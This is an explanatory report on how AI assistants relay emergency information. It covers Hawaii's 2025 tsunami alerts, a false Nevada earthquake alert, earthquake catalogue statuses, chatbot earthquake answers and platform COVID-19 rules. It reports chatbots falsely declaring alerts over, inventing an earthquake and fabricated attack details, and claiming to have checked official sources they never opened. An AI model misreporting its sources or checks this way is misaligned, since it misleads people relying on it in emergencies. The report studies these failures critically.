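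Officials made reassuring remarks that an assistant could have mistaken for an all-clear. Governor Josh Green said that "no wave of consequence" had hit Hawaii as of 8:30 p.m., according to Big Island Now's *Hawaiʻi Gov. Josh Green said no wave of consequence has hit islands* (2025). The warning stayed in force for two more hours, and the gauge at Kahului had already measured 1.74 metres, though the centre did not publish that reading until 9:27 p.m. At 9:50 p.m., Hawaiʻi Tourism Authority's *Tsunami Update #1* (2025) reported waves smaller than the models had predicted. It also told people to keep away from the coast until the centre gave an all-clear, but a summary of its first lines would leave out that instruction.

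Confusing time zones is another way to misread a genuine cancellation. McCreery's timeline lists the end of Hawaii's advisory at 18:58 UTC, which was 8:58 the next morning in Hawaii. A reader who took this for local time would think the alert ended at 6:58 p.m., before the first wave arrived. McCreery compiled the timeline afterwards, so it can't have misled anyone that evening, but the live messages also mixed the two clocks, with headings in Hawaii time and gauge readings in UTC.

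A model can write "according to the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center" or "I have checked tsunami.gov" without having opened any page. It produces these sentences, like any others, by predicting likely words, and reports about tsunami alerts very often name the centre. When an assistant does run a search, its software can record the query, the time and the pages returned, but a reader can't tell from the reply's wording whether such a record exists.

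The centre numbered its messages from 1 to 20, so anyone can confirm that it sent Hawaii no cancellation before the last one. This proves that any earlier reply saying Hawaii's alert was over was false, but it doesn't show whether the assistant read the wrong page, misread the right one or read nothing. If xAI, the company behind Grok, kept its logs, they could show which pages the chatbot retrieved.

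Grok may instead have repeated a rumour from X. In *Fact check*, Baig, Weber and colleagues (2025) examined false and misleading posts from that day, including an AI-generated picture of a flooded Californian island and old footage of waves in Greenland and South Africa. Most made the disaster look worse than it was, and none falsely said that the alert had been cancelled. This makes the rumour explanation somewhat less likely, though the journalists looked at only a handful of posts.

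### Why a false "cancelled" is worse than a false "still active"

Suppose someone who had left the harbour at Kahului that afternoon asked an assistant at 6:45 p.m. whether the warning was still in effect, and the assistant wrongly said it was over. The user could have been back at the water when the first waves arrived 25 minutes later, and quite possibly still there for the highest one at 8:09 p.m. If the same person had asked at 9:15 the next morning and the assistant had wrongly said the advisory was still active, the user would have stayed off the beach longer than necessary.

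The two errors also differ in how easily the user discovers them. Someone who believes a warning is still active has a reason to keep checking and will probably see the cancellation before long, while someone who believes it is over has no reason to look again. On 29 July, the next official message would have corrected the user at Kahului, but not until 8:00 p.m., and only if the user had read it.

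A false "still active" also does harm, which can be serious during a full warning. Many residents of Hilo, on Hawaii's largest island, complained of bottlenecks during the evacuation and feared becoming trapped in a future disaster, according to Straight Arrow News' *Officials, experts grapple with how to improve tsunami warning issues in July*. Businger (2025), an atmospheric scientist at the University of Hawaii, argued that "misaligned emergency communication" had overwhelmed the state, rather than big waves. Officials forecast waves of 3 to 10 feet in exposed harbours, and the gauge at Kahului measured 5.7 feet, so the forecast does not seem to have been far off there. Still, Businger's complaint is a reason for assistants not to exaggerate an alert or prolong it just to be safe.

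An assistant can instead require stronger evidence to say that an alert is over than to say that it is still in force. The centre's final message for Hawaii gave the state, the type of alert and the minute it ended. If an assistant can't find all three in a message about the current earthquake, it should give the last confirmed status with its time and say that it has found no cancellation. Machine-readable alerts make this check easier by putting each item in its own field.

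### How an official name makes an error more believable

Users who know that the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center decides when an alert ends will probably doubt an assistant that says "it's over" without citing a source. If the reply adds "according to the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center", the same users may assume the assistant has already checked. A false attribution is therefore most likely to mislead people who have learned to rely on official sources. It also undermines deference, because the assistant appears to defer to the centre while contradicting it.

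False attribution is common outside emergencies. Nolan (2025), in *AI search engines are confidently wrong more than half the time*, reported on a study of how AI search engines cite their sources. OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Millions of Misinformation Answers Daily* (2026) summarises later work by The New York Times and the company Oumi, who found unreliable citations and wrong or unsupported answers in about 9% to 15% of the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. The OECD's summary is AI-generated, so its figures deserve some caution. Neither study measured how often assistants get a tsunami warning wrong.

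An assistant can let users verify its attribution in a few seconds by identifying and linking to the message it relies on. At 4 p.m. on 29 July, for example, it could have written, "The warning for Hawaii is still in force, according to message 4 from the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center, sent at 3:51 p.m." Because a model can invent a message number, it is safer for the assistant's software to copy the number and time from the retrieved message than for the model to write them.

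### Later emergencies

Grok made different errors after the December 2025 mass shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney. According to the OECD's *Grok AI Spreads Misinformation About Bondi Beach Terror Attack* (2025), the chatbot misidentified key people and fabricated details of the attack. Those errors could harm the people it named and confuse the public, but none involved saying that an official warning had ended.

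It is unclear whether an assistant falsely said an official warning was over in 2026. *Hikers who used AI to plan trip had to be rescued* (Williams, 2026) describes a loosely related case from that September, in which rescuers had to help three novice hikers on Mount Shasta in California who had used Google's Gemini to plan their trip. The failure was in the planning, and no warning was involved. In November, people rather than an assistant made the mistake on the night of the false sirens in Washington State.

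A lack of reported cases would not mean much. Grok answers many questions in public posts on X, where anyone can see and copy a mistake. Most other assistants reply in private, and a false cancellation becomes known only if the user notices and publishes it. This may be part of why Grok appears so often in the public record. The record also can't show how often current models make the error, since developers have replaced the models of July 2025.

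One of Beaty's proposals is that authorities announce the all-clear as deliberately as the original warning, with consistent branding and a digital signature. This would help both people and assistants. In Hawaii the centre's final message was clear, but it went out the next morning, after hours of informal reassurance from other officials. A false all-clear may also be hard for officials to correct once it spreads. Civil Beat's *Extreme Weather Is Creating A Perfect Storm Of Misinformation* (2026) reports that rumours now travel too fast for emergency managers to keep up.

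## The December 2025 Nevada alert: an earthquake that did not happen

At 8:06 a.m. on 4 December 2025, people in California and Nevada received a phone alert about a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, with instructions to "drop, cover and hold on". No earthquake had occurred. The alert came from ShakeAlert, the early warning system that USGS runs for California, Oregon and Washington. An assistant that relayed this official alert would have been wrong for several minutes.

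### How the false alert came about

ShakeAlert detects earthquakes that have just begun, rather than predicting them, and tries to warn people before the shaking reaches them. Seismometers near the epicentre register the first waves, software estimates the location and magnitude, and the alert travels to phones much faster than the waves travel through rock. According to The New York Times' *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (2025), the system has nearly 1,700 stations in the three states it covers. It also takes in data from Nevada, because people in neighbouring states can feel Nevada's earthquakes.

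Alerts reached the San Francisco Bay Area, nearly 200 miles from the supposed epicentre (Fang, 2025). At least one television station reported on the earthquake, according to KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by ‘Something Out in the Field’*. Police near the supposed epicentre had noticed no shaking (Coast FM, *'Drop and cover' earthquake alert turns out to be false alarm*, 2025).

USGS had deleted the earthquake from its website by 8:20 a.m., according to KFI AM 640's *USGS Shares False Report On 5.9-Magnitude Earthquake In US* (2025), so the record was up for at most 14 minutes. SFist's *That 5.9M Earthquake Warning Out of Nevada* (2025) reports that the agency's public post cancelling the alert came at 8:45. For at least 25 minutes, anyone looking for the earthquake would have found neither the record nor an announcement that it had never happened.

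The explanation took longer and changed twice. On the day, Robert de Groot, who leads ShakeAlert's operations team, told KQED that at least four stations had detected ground motion and that "something triggered the system, but it wasn't an earthquake." About a week later, scientists told The New York Times that a faulty power system at one Nevada station had contributed, and that the software should have discarded the bad data. On 13 January, USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) reported that the software had misread signals from five stations as one earthquake. Three stations had sent false readings because communications between Reno and the processing centres malfunctioned, a fourth had a faulty seismometer, and the fifth, in a built-up area, had picked up local noise. USGS wrote that its safeguards had "proved insufficient".

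Agreement among several stations guards against a single broken instrument only if the stations fail independently. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each station has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sending a false signal in a given hour. The chance that three independent stations all do so in the same hour is one in a billion. If a fault in a shared communications link makes all three send false signals once in 1,000 hours, the chance rises to 1 in 1,000. The asteroid centres' shared telescope data posed a similar risk.

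### From detection to a reviewed record

A phone alert goes out within seconds, and an entry in the USGS earthquake catalogue follows a few minutes later, usually as an automatic record that no seismologist has checked yet. USGS's *ComCat Event Terms* explains that each entry has one field for its status ("automatic", "reviewed" or "deleted") and another for the time of its last update. An assistant connected to the data feed can read both fields.

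A seismologist then reviews the record. This can range from a quick check that the earthquake is real to a careful reanalysis, and it often changes the magnitude. On 2 April 2026, for example, USGS first reported a magnitude of 4.9 for an earthquake near Boulder Creek, California, then lowered it to 4.6, according to ABC30's *4.6-magnitude earthquake in Northern California rattles Bay Area, USGS says* (2026). That earthquake was real, and one Berkeley resident wrote that they got an alert about 30 seconds before feeling it (The Berkeley Scanner, *Santa Cruz County earthquake jolts Bay Area*, 2026).

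If the earthquake is not real, the seismologist deletes the record. USGS accepts some false records so that it can publish quickly. It explains in *Why do some earthquakes disappear from the map/list?* that stricter quality standards would also hold back records of real earthquakes.

Many of the phantom earthquakes in USGS's *Errata for Latest Earthquakes* began with a real earthquake far away. When waves from a magnitude 7.4 earthquake in Mexico crossed Southern California in March 2012, software there registered them as six local earthquakes and published three, which analysts cancelled within 5 minutes. A phantom caused by an Alaskan earthquake in 2015 stayed posted for up to 15 minutes. A phantom magnitude 6.0 in Puerto Rico, caused by a botched test at the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center, stayed posted for about 10. In March 2026 the automatic system reported several phantom Californian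 earthquakes of magnitude 3.2 to 3.8, though this time without loud phone alarms (SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026)).

Human review makes a record much more reliable, but reviewers also make mistakes. In April 2012 a duty seismologist issued a reviewed report of an earthquake that the software had put in the wrong place, and the error stayed up for about ten minutes. In August 2010 staff in Utah confirmed an earthquake that had not happened, then cancelled the report about 35 minutes later.

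Reports of real earthquakes can also be deleted. In August 2011 an analyst accidentally deleted a magnitude 3.5 earthquake near San Leandro, California, and it took about 40 minutes to restore the web page. Seismologists also delete duplicates when two networks report the same earthquake. An assistant therefore can't treat a deletion alone as proof that nothing happened. It should look for the reason, which USGS often gives on the deleted event's page. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the note in the Nevada case began "The event did not occur".

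### What an assistant should say at one minute, ten minutes and two hours

| Time | What official sources showed | A suitable reply |
|---|---|---|
| 8:07 a.m. | An alert, and perhaps no catalogue record yet | "Drop, cover and hold on now. ShakeAlert sent an alert at 8:06 for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City. It is automatic and may change." |
| 8:16 a.m., if the record was still up | An automatic record | "USGS lists a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, but no seismologist has checked the record yet." |
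| 8:16 a.m., if the record had gone | A deletion without a public explanation | "USGS has deleted its record of the earthquake. The alert may have been false, but I have found no statement confirming that." |
| 10:06 a.m. | A public cancellation | "There was no earthquake. USGS cancelled the alert and is investigating the cause." |

In the first minute, an assistant has to tell the user what to do before giving the magnitude and the caveats, and the instruction has to suit where the user is. USGS's *What should I do DURING an earthquake?* tells people indoors to stay there and get under a desk or table, people outside to move into the open, and drivers to stop carefully, away from bridges and overpasses. An assistant can give this advice without waiting for a search.

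By 8:16, the 8:06 alert was no longer a reason to stay under a table. The strongest waves travel through the Earth's crust at very roughly 3.5 km per second, so they would have covered the 300 km or so to San Francisco in about a minute and a half. An assistant could have worked this out and told the user that any shaking from the reported earthquake should have passed, whether or not the record was right. It should still have mentioned aftershocks, because at that point the earthquake might have been real.

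Finding no record in the catalogue at 8:07 would have meant very little, because the catalogue usually takes longer than a minute to list an earthquake. By 10:06, the same result would have been strong evidence against a magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada, since dozens of stations would have recorded it.

Checking a reply against the official page would not have caught the error in the first few minutes. The Los Angeles Times uses a program, Quakebot, to turn USGS data into an article, which an editor reviews before publication (*Navigating Earthquake Information in the Age of AI*, 2025). If an editor had compared such an article with the USGS page while the false record was up, the two would have matched. The status field was the useful clue, so an assistant should report it in words along with the magnitude.

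### How likely a fresh alert is to be real

*Status and performance of the ShakeAlert® earthquake early warning system* (Lux, Smith and colleagues, 2024) contains the official count. Between 17 October 2019 and 1 September 2023, ShakeAlert created 95 events with an estimated magnitude of at least 4.5, the threshold for alerting the public. Real earthquakes caused 94 of them, or 98.9%.

The same paper labels seven of the events "false", which seems to contradict that figure. Under the system's internal definition, an event is false if the catalogue contains no earthquake within 100 km and 30 seconds of it. Six of the seven were real earthquakes that the software had badly misplaced, mostly at the edges of the network. The resulting 7% rate is correct under that definition, but an assistant that reported it as the false alarm rate would be counting six real earthquakes as false alarms. The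 system also failed to produce a solution for four catalogued earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more, so the absence of an alert does not prove that there was no earthquake.

A newer count gives almost the same result. After the Nevada alert, the team behind MyShake, an app that delivers them, said the system had delivered more than 170 real alerts since 2019. De Groot called Nevada the first "through and through" false delivery, so presumably the phantom in the earlier count never reached phones. At one false alert in about 171, a new alert is 99.4% likely to be real. The true rate is uncertain because this count includes only one false alert, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1 false alert in 7,000 to 1 in 30. About 99% is a fair summary, though a careful estimate for an alert in Nevada, at the edge of the network, would have been somewhat lower.

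A search could also turn up a much worse figure. *The Government's Earthquake Warning System Has a 30% Accuracy Rate* (Phelan, 2026) reports on a USGS study of how well fibre-optic cables can be used to estimate an earthquake's size. ShakeAlert had a precision of 30% in identifying earthquakes of magnitude 5.4 or more from the first four seconds of data, compared with about 79% for the cables. The 30% is about telling large earthquakes from smaller ones, but an assistant that read only the headline might tell a user that seven out of ten alerts are false.

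A user's report of feeling no shaking is stronger evidence of a false alert when the user is close to the supposed epicentre. Suppose the odds that an alert is real start at 99 to 1, and only 1 person in 1,000 close to a magnitude 5.9 earthquake would notice nothing. If someone in Dayton, next to the supposed epicentre, reports no shaking after two minutes, the odds fall to 99 × 1/1,000, or about 1 to 10. If half the people in San Francisco would notice nothing, the same report from there lowers the odds only to about 50 to 1. Alerts go even to places where the system expects only "weak" shaking, so people in Oakland and Berkeley received one in June 2026 for a real magnitude 5.6 earthquake in Mendocino County and felt little (ABC7 San Francisco's *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* (2026)).

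None of this affects what an assistant should tell someone who has just received an alert. The State of California's *Get Alerts* tells people to drop, cover and hold on when they receive an alert or feel shaking. Suppose 2% of people who get a genuine alert then experience shaking strong enough to hurt them. If 1% of alerts are false, the risk after an alert is 1.98% instead of 2%. Anyone willing to get under a table for a 2% risk of injury should do it for 1.98%, and probably for 1%, which would be the risk if half of all alerts were false. Frequent false alarms might make people less willing to respond, but there has been only one in six years.

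There is also no time to check. *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* (Lux, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) reports that people had at most 5 to 55 seconds of warning, depending on where they were, before potentially damaging shaking from the magnitude 7.0 earthquake off Cape Mendocino in December 2024. Typing a question to an assistant could use up all of that time, and so could the assistant's search for confirmation. People therefore have to rely mostly on the phone alert for warning, and an assistant will mostly hear from them afterwards. The paper also lists the handling of spurious triggers among the potential problems that the 2024 earthquake revealed, a year before spurious triggers set off the Nevada alert.

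### What earthquake agencies can and cannot say about the future

After an earthquake, agencies can estimate the probability that a larger one will follow. On 28 November 2026 a magnitude 5.0 earthquake struck off Manhattan Beach, near Los Angeles. The Southern California Seismic Network's *11/28/2026, M5.0 near Manhattan Beach* (2026) reported 98 earthquakes in the sequence by 8:27 that evening, including two more of magnitude 4 or above. It forecast further activity over the next few days and put the chance of a larger earthquake at about 5%, falling with time.

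An assistant can relay the 5% estimate along with the time it was issued. Aftershocks become rarer roughly in inverse proportion to the time since the main earthquake, so the tenth day brings about a tenth as many as the first. A week later, someone who took the 5% as the current chance would badly overestimate it.

No agency can predict the date of an earthquake, and the records from Manhattan Beach suggest why. In the three days before the magnitude 5.0 earthquake there, the network recorded only one earthquake within 10 km. It had a magnitude of 1.6, and tremors that small are routine in California.

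A magnitude 7.5 earthquake struck off Aomori, in northern Japan, on 8 December 2025, and a post on Threads that had mentioned a possible disaster on that date drew admiring replies. The Japan Meteorological Agency responded that the government "does not announce earthquake predictions", including the date of a very large one (The Star's *Disinformation spreads on social media after Japan quake* (2025)). If a user asks about a rumoured official Japanese warning that names the day of a future earthquake, an assistant can say that the government does not issue such warnings, even if the agency has never addressed that rumour.

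The Threads post is weak evidence of an ability to predict earthquakes. If 365 people each name a different day of the year, one of them will be right about the next large earthquake, and people will share that person's post. The same thing happened after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake in Kumamoto, in southwestern Japan, on 28 July 2026. The Korean journalist 설 (2026) reported in *외국인이 폭발물 설치했다"⋯日 구마모토 강진에 '가짜뉴스' 확산* that a post with a map, whose author claimed to have predicted the location, had more than 3.4 million views by the next day. To test such a claim, an assistant would need the author's earlier posts, including the failed predictions.

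Others claimed that the Kumamoto earthquake was man-made. One post had over two million views in two days, according to Jiji Press' *Expert Warns of Disinformation over Kumamoto Earthquake* (2026). The Straits Times' *Claims of man-made quake spread online in Japan after Kumamoto disaster* (2026) found that hundreds of posts on X had mentioned an "artificial earthquake" in the days before the Kumamoto earthquake. People evidently post about artificial earthquakes all the time, so some posts will precede any earthquake.

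The Seismological Society of Japan replied that someone would have to drill a hole 10 km deep, which is difficult, and that making such an earthquake was "not realistic". The society is a scholarly body with no mandate to issue warnings, so a rule of relaying only official sources would exclude its explanation. An assistant can also check the scale of the claim itself, so it can safely answer independently here. By the standard formula, a magnitude 7.1 earthquake radiates about 10^(1.5 × 7.1 + 4.8) joules, or 2.8 × 10^15, equivalent to about 670,000 tonnes of TNT.

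### Chatbots and the Malibu earthquakes, real and invented

Chatbots have made up earthquakes even when no sensor was faulty. Stanley, Wardle and McBride asked ChatGPT, Claude, Meta AI and Google's AI Overview three questions for *Earthquake News in the Age of AI*, a talk at the 2025 annual meeting of SCEC, a Californian earthquake research centre. They based the test on a real magnitude 4.7 earthquake near Malibu on 12 September 2024 and sorted 201 lines of answers by theme.

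The researchers first gave the chatbots an earthquake's magnitude, place and date and asked them to describe it. The 43 lines of answers were accurate and drew mainly on news organisations and on automated articles built from USGS data. The researchers then asked what "the Malibu earthquake" could teach people about preparing for an earthquake, without specifying which one they meant. The 36 lines of answers varied widely. Claude said it did not have enough information. ChatGPT described a nonexistent magnitude 6.8 earthquake on 15 March 2024, which it said had damaged Malibu Pier and many homes, and falsely credited ShakeAlert with giving residents crucial seconds of warning. Finally, the researchers asked for general safety advice. They rated the 122 lines of answers highly accurate, although the chatbots did not take the user's location into account.

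The researchers found an online article about the same imaginary earthquake that ChatGPT had described, and they called ChatGPT's answer a hallucination based on a hallucination. ChatGPT had retrieved false information, which is a different problem from having outdated facts in its weights.

The study is small, covers one earthquake, and counts lines of text rather than separate trials, so it gives no error rate. The researchers could not reproduce the chatbots' answers, and the results predate current models.

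The Nevada alert created a similar risk. Sierra Daily News' *Magnitude 5.9 Earthquake Strikes Near Carson City Nevada Causing Strong Shaking* (2025) describes the nonexistent earthquake as real and credits USGS with the report. An assistant asked what people can learn from "the 2025 Carson City earthquake" could retrieve that page and attribute to USGS an earthquake that the agency has withdrawn. Checking the current catalogue before answering would prevent this. It would also have shown that the Malibu earthquake was invented, because a magnitude 6.8 earthquake in California could not be missing from the catalogue months later.

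## COVID-19: company rules that made health authorities the standard

During the COVID-19 pandemic, YouTube and Facebook removed millions of posts and videos under rules that relied on health authorities to say what was false. This was the largest trial so far of company rules requiring deference to official sources. The rules went further than an assistant does when it relays an official statement, because they allowed removal of content for contradicting the authorities. Within two years, the authorities had changed their positions on how the virus spreads and who should wear a mask.

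### What the rules required

In April 2020 Susan Wojcicki, then YouTube's chief executive, told CNN that "anything that would go against World Health Organization recommendations" would violate YouTube's policy, according to BBC's *Coronavirus*. Her examples were people promoting vitamin C or turmeric as cures. The written policy, which the Oxford Internet Institute (2020) dates to May, banned content that posed "a serious risk of egregious harm" and named WHO and local health authorities as the authoritative sources. In October YouTube extended the ban to vaccine claims that contradicted the consensus of either, though it still allowed videos about "broad concerns" over vaccines (World Economic Forum, 2020).

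A later version of YouTube's *Medical misinformation policy* warned that the rules might lag behind new official guidance. A video could therefore follow an authority's newest advice and still break YouTube's rules.

Facebook, which later renamed itself Meta, adopted its policy on 28 January 2020, two days before WHO declared an international emergency. According to Meta (2022), the company would remove a claim during a public health emergency if health authorities said the claim was false and could directly contribute to imminent physical harm. Meta did not judge for itself whether a claim was true. By June 2022 it had listed 80 claims for removal.

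Meta helped choose which claims the authorities judged. *Policy advisory opinion 2022-01, Removal of COVID-19 misinformation* (2023), by the Oversight Board that Meta set up to review its moderation, found that Meta often spotted a claim on its platforms and then asked a health authority about it. In one exchange the opinion describes, Meta asked whether it was false that COVID-19 vaccines cause heart attacks. The authority replied that there was "no evidence" that they do, and mentioned reported cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after vaccination. This careful answer did not call the claim false, but a list of banned claims cannot record that distinction.

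### "NOT airborne"

*Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game* recounts that WHO's director-general said the virus was airborne at a press conference on 11 February 2020, then corrected himself, saying he had meant that it spread "via droplets or respiratory transmission". On 28 March, WHO posted on Twitter, "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne".

The dispute was about the size of the particles that carry the virus. Large droplets fall to the ground within a metre or two, so keeping a short distance and washing hands should prevent most infections. Aerosols are small enough to hang in the air and build up in a closed room, so people may catch the virus from someone across the room and also need ventilation. The table traces WHO's wording as recorded in *Changing views of how COVID spreads*, a timeline published by *Nature*.

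| Date | WHO's position | Days since the post |
|---|---|---|
| 28 March 2020 | The virus is not airborne | 0 |
| 9 July 2020 | Short-range aerosol spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms "cannot be ruled out" | 103 |
| 20 October 2020 | Aerosol spread can occur in such rooms | 206 |
| 30 April 2021 | Aerosols can stay suspended or travel more than a metre | 398 |
| 23 December 2021 | WHO uses the word "airborne" for the virus | 635 |

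WHO took a little over three months to stop denying aerosol spread outside hospitals, almost seven months to accept it, and 21 months to call COVID-19 airborne. It made the first change in the same week that 239 scientists from 32 countries published an open letter asking it to revise its advice. WHO had responded that their evidence was unconvincing, according to *Communicating scientific uncertainty in a rapidly evolving situation*.

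The delay had several causes. *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* points to the experts advising WHO, most of whom were clinicians with a background in hospital infections. They engaged little with laboratory evidence that speaking and singing produce large numbers of aerosols, or with the repeated failure to grow the virus from surfaces. *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* traces the problem to an error from 1910, when the public health official Charles Chapin took easy infection at close range as a sign of spread by droplets. Aerosols are also most concentrated near the person who breathes them out, so close-range infection doesn't show which of the two spread the disease. Protective equipment was also scarce, and WHO worried that officials in newly affected countries were using up hazmat suits.

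Some of the disagreement was over the word "airborne", which infection specialists used more narrowly than other scientists did. WHO eventually brought the disciplines together to agree on terms in its *Global technical consultation report on proposed terminology for pathogens* (2024). Yuguo Li, who co-chaired the technical group, said consensus hadn't been easy (CIDRAP's *Global health groups propose new terminology for pathogens*). But the dispute was also about how the virus spread, because WHO's post also said the droplets were too heavy to hang in the air.

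Taken literally, Wojcicki's rule banned videos by the scientists who turned out to be right. It is unclear whether YouTube removed any. The standard changed so completely that by June 2022 Facebook's list of banned claims included the statement that COVID-19 cannot be transmitted through the air. Taken literally, that entry would have covered WHO's own post.

### Masks before and after April 2020

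On 29 February 2020, the US surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told Americans on Twitter to stop buying masks, saying that they were not effective in protecting the general public and that health workers needed them. On 3 April, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended cloth face coverings in public places where people couldn't keep their distance. It cited new evidence that people without symptoms could spread the virus.

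WHO's guidance of 6 April still did not recommend masks for healthy people in the community, and WHO began to encourage them in some public settings only on 5 June, 63 days after the CDC. During those 63 days, an American video urging everyone to wear a mask followed the local authority's advice but went against WHO's. YouTube probably didn't remove such videos, but a company that names two authorities in a rule needs to state which one prevails.

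The platforms then enforced the new position. In July 2020, Facebook, Twitter and YouTube removed a viral video in which doctors made false claims, including that people didn't need masks (CBS News' *'You Don't Need Masks'; Facebook, Twitter, YouTube Remove Video*). In February 2021, Facebook banned the claim that masks do not prevent the spread of COVID-19 (Michigan Public, 2021), although the surgeon general had said something very similar less than a year before.

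YouTube's removal of a video of a Florida panel in April 2021 is a harder case. Governor Ron DeSantis had spoken with four scientists for almost two hours, and YouTube objected to several remarks that children should not wear masks. KFF Health News' *Censorship or Misinformation?* reviewed the research and sided with the CDC, which recommended masks from the age of two. But in one of the clips YouTube cited, Jay Bhattacharya, a Stanford professor, accurately said that a year earlier many experts would have called masks for the general public "not evidence-based". WHO and UNICEF also disagreed with the CDC about the youngest children, advising against requiring masks for those aged five and under.

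### Where the virus came from

On 8 February 2021, after consulting WHO and others, Facebook added the claim that the virus was "man-made or manufactured" to the list of "debunked" claims it banned. It lifted the ban on this claim on 26 May, citing "ongoing investigations into the origin of COVID-19". *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020), a page that the company kept updating, contains both announcements. Facebook had called the claim debunked while the question was still open, and nobody had shown between the two announcements that the virus was man-made.

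The ban is also hard to reconcile with the condition about physical harm, since a belief about the virus's origin doesn't obviously lead anyone to catch it. Probably the best argument for a link to physical harm came from Asian Americans Advancing Justice, a civil rights organisation, which told the Oversight Board that people had blamed Asian Americans for bringing the virus to the United States.

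The ban's scope was easy to misunderstand. The Associated Press (2021) described it as covering claims that the virus "was created in a Chinese lab". A natural virus that escaped from a laboratory would be neither man-made nor manufactured, but a hurried moderator might have missed the difference.

### How the companies withdrew the rules

In July 2022, Meta asked the Oversight Board whether its COVID-19 misinformation policy was still appropriate (Clegg 2022, *Meta Asks Oversight Board to Advise on COVID-19 Misinformation Policies*). In April 2023, the Board advised Meta to keep removing dangerous falsehoods while WHO's emergency declaration lasted, and to start reassessing all 80 claims covered by the policy. WHO ended the emergency in May. In June, Meta dropped the rules in the United States and other countries that no longer considered the pandemic a national emergency, according to Engadget's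 *Meta rolls back COVID-19 misinformation rules in many countries*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote to Congress in August 2024 that the government had been wrong to pressure the company over COVID-19 content, but also that "we own our decisions" (Fortune 2024).

YouTube ended several of its COVID-19 rules in 2023 and the remaining standalone ones in 2024. TheBlaze, a conservative outlet, noticed that YouTube had deleted its two rules on masks without an announcement. On 23 September 2025, lawyers for Alphabet, YouTube's parent company, told the House Judiciary Committee that creators banned under the old rules could apply to return (CBS News' *YouTube to start bringing back accounts of creators banned for misinformation*). Their letter called YouTube's reliance on health authorities "well-intentioned" (The A.V. Club's *COVID-19 misinformation is back on the menu because YouTube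 "values conservative voices"*) but said it should not have come "at the expense of public debate". It also accused the Biden administration of pressing YouTube to remove videos that broke no rules.

Raskin (2025), the committee's senior Democrat, replied that 20 Alphabet employees had given the committee a different account, under penalty for false statements. None of those he quoted could recall any coercion. Raskin had a partisan interest and chose the extracts, and "not that I can recall" is weaker than a denial. But YouTube adopted its standard before Biden took office. It had removed about 200,000 videos by October 2020 and extended its rule to vaccines that month. Alphabet also had political reasons to disown the rules. Within days of the letter, it agreed to pay $24.5 million to settle a lawsuit by Donald Trump. Its regret is therefore weak evidence that the rules did more harm than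 good.

YouTube's current *Medical misinformation policy* no longer names WHO, but it still bans seriously harmful content that contradicts local health authorities' guidance. One of its examples is the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. That example became awkward in 2025, when the CDC changed its page on vaccines and autism.

### The evidence in defence of the rules

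Health officials had very little evidence at first, but they couldn't wait for good studies before giving advice. In January 2020 WHO's website had a single page about the virus, and the CDC labelled its guidance "interim" and wrote that it was unclear how easily the virus spread between people. WHO's post on airborne spread began with the word "FACT", but the CDC's wording shows that an authority can give advice early and still admit its uncertainty.

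Thin evidence also doesn't determine which way to err. *Science for Pandemic Preparedness* argues for precaution and cites an independent panel that reviewed the pandemic response. The panel thought WHO should have told countries to assume the virus spread between people until evidence showed otherwise. The same reasoning would have favoured opening windows in March 2020, with almost no downside.

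Most of what the platforms removed was very probably false, though nobody has measured the share. Meta's list of banned claims included that vaccines make people magnetic, that masks contain "nano worms" and that 5G networks spread the disease. Between March 2020 and July 2022, Meta removed 27 million pieces of content and restored 1.3 million (4.8%) after appeals. This is not an error rate, because many users never appealed and Meta reviewed appeals only when it had capacity. A successful appeal might also show only that a post didn't match a banned claim, not that it was true.

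Meta told the Board that it had reversed itself on at least two of the roughly 80 claims on the list, one about the virus's origin and one about its death rate. Two mistakes would be a good record for any adviser in a crisis, but there may have been more, because Meta had not asked the health authorities to review the remaining claims.

Leaving falsehoods up also carried risks. In 2019, Meta removed false health claims in Pakistan after a series of deadly attacks on polio vaccinators that were linked to rumours about the vaccine. The Board cited studies that associated online misinformation during the pandemic with disregard for health guidance and less willingness to be tested or vaccinated. The Oxford researchers cite a survey in which 60% of people who blamed 5G for COVID-19 symptoms said much of their knowledge about the virus came from YouTube. That figure can't show whether YouTube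 convinced them or they went there because they already believed the 5G claim.

It is less clear that removal reduced these harms. Experts told the Board that misinformation on Meta's platforms fell substantially once removals began, but they complained that Meta withheld the data needed to measure the effect.

There is better evidence on a milder measure, the neutral labels Meta put on posts about COVID-19 to refer users to official information. In a global experiment, some users saw the labels without limit, others saw each label once every three days or once every 30 days, and some saw none. The amount of misinformation did not differ significantly between the unlimited group and the others. Users who saw each label once every 30 days were the most likely to click on it. Meta's early research also suggested that the labels might have no effect on what people knew or thought about vaccines.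 If an assistant attaches the same official link to every answer about an outbreak, most users will probably ignore it.

### Why outbreak figures lag

An infected person enters an official count only after falling ill, getting a test, receiving a result and having a health authority report it. WHO then has to collect and publish the national figures. The table follows one patient in the 2026 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, whose case was reported just in time to be included in the 11,613 confirmed cases that WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* gave for 17 November. The delays are invented, though the incubation time is within Ebola's usual range of 2 to 21 days.

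| Step | Delay | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Infection | | 2 November |
| First symptoms | 8 days | 10 November |
| Test | 4 days | 14 November |
| Laboratory result | 2 days | 16 November |
| National count | 1 day | 17 November |
| User reads the figure, just before the next update | 13 days | 30 November |

On 30 November, the newest official figure would cover infections up to about 2 November, 28 days earlier. WHO's count had risen by 3,723 in the 55 days before 17 November, or about 68 cases a day. At that pace, another 28 days would add roughly 1,900 infections, for a total of about 13,500. Although correct for its date, the official figure would be 14% too low as an answer to "How many people have caught it?". It would also leave out everyone who was never tested.

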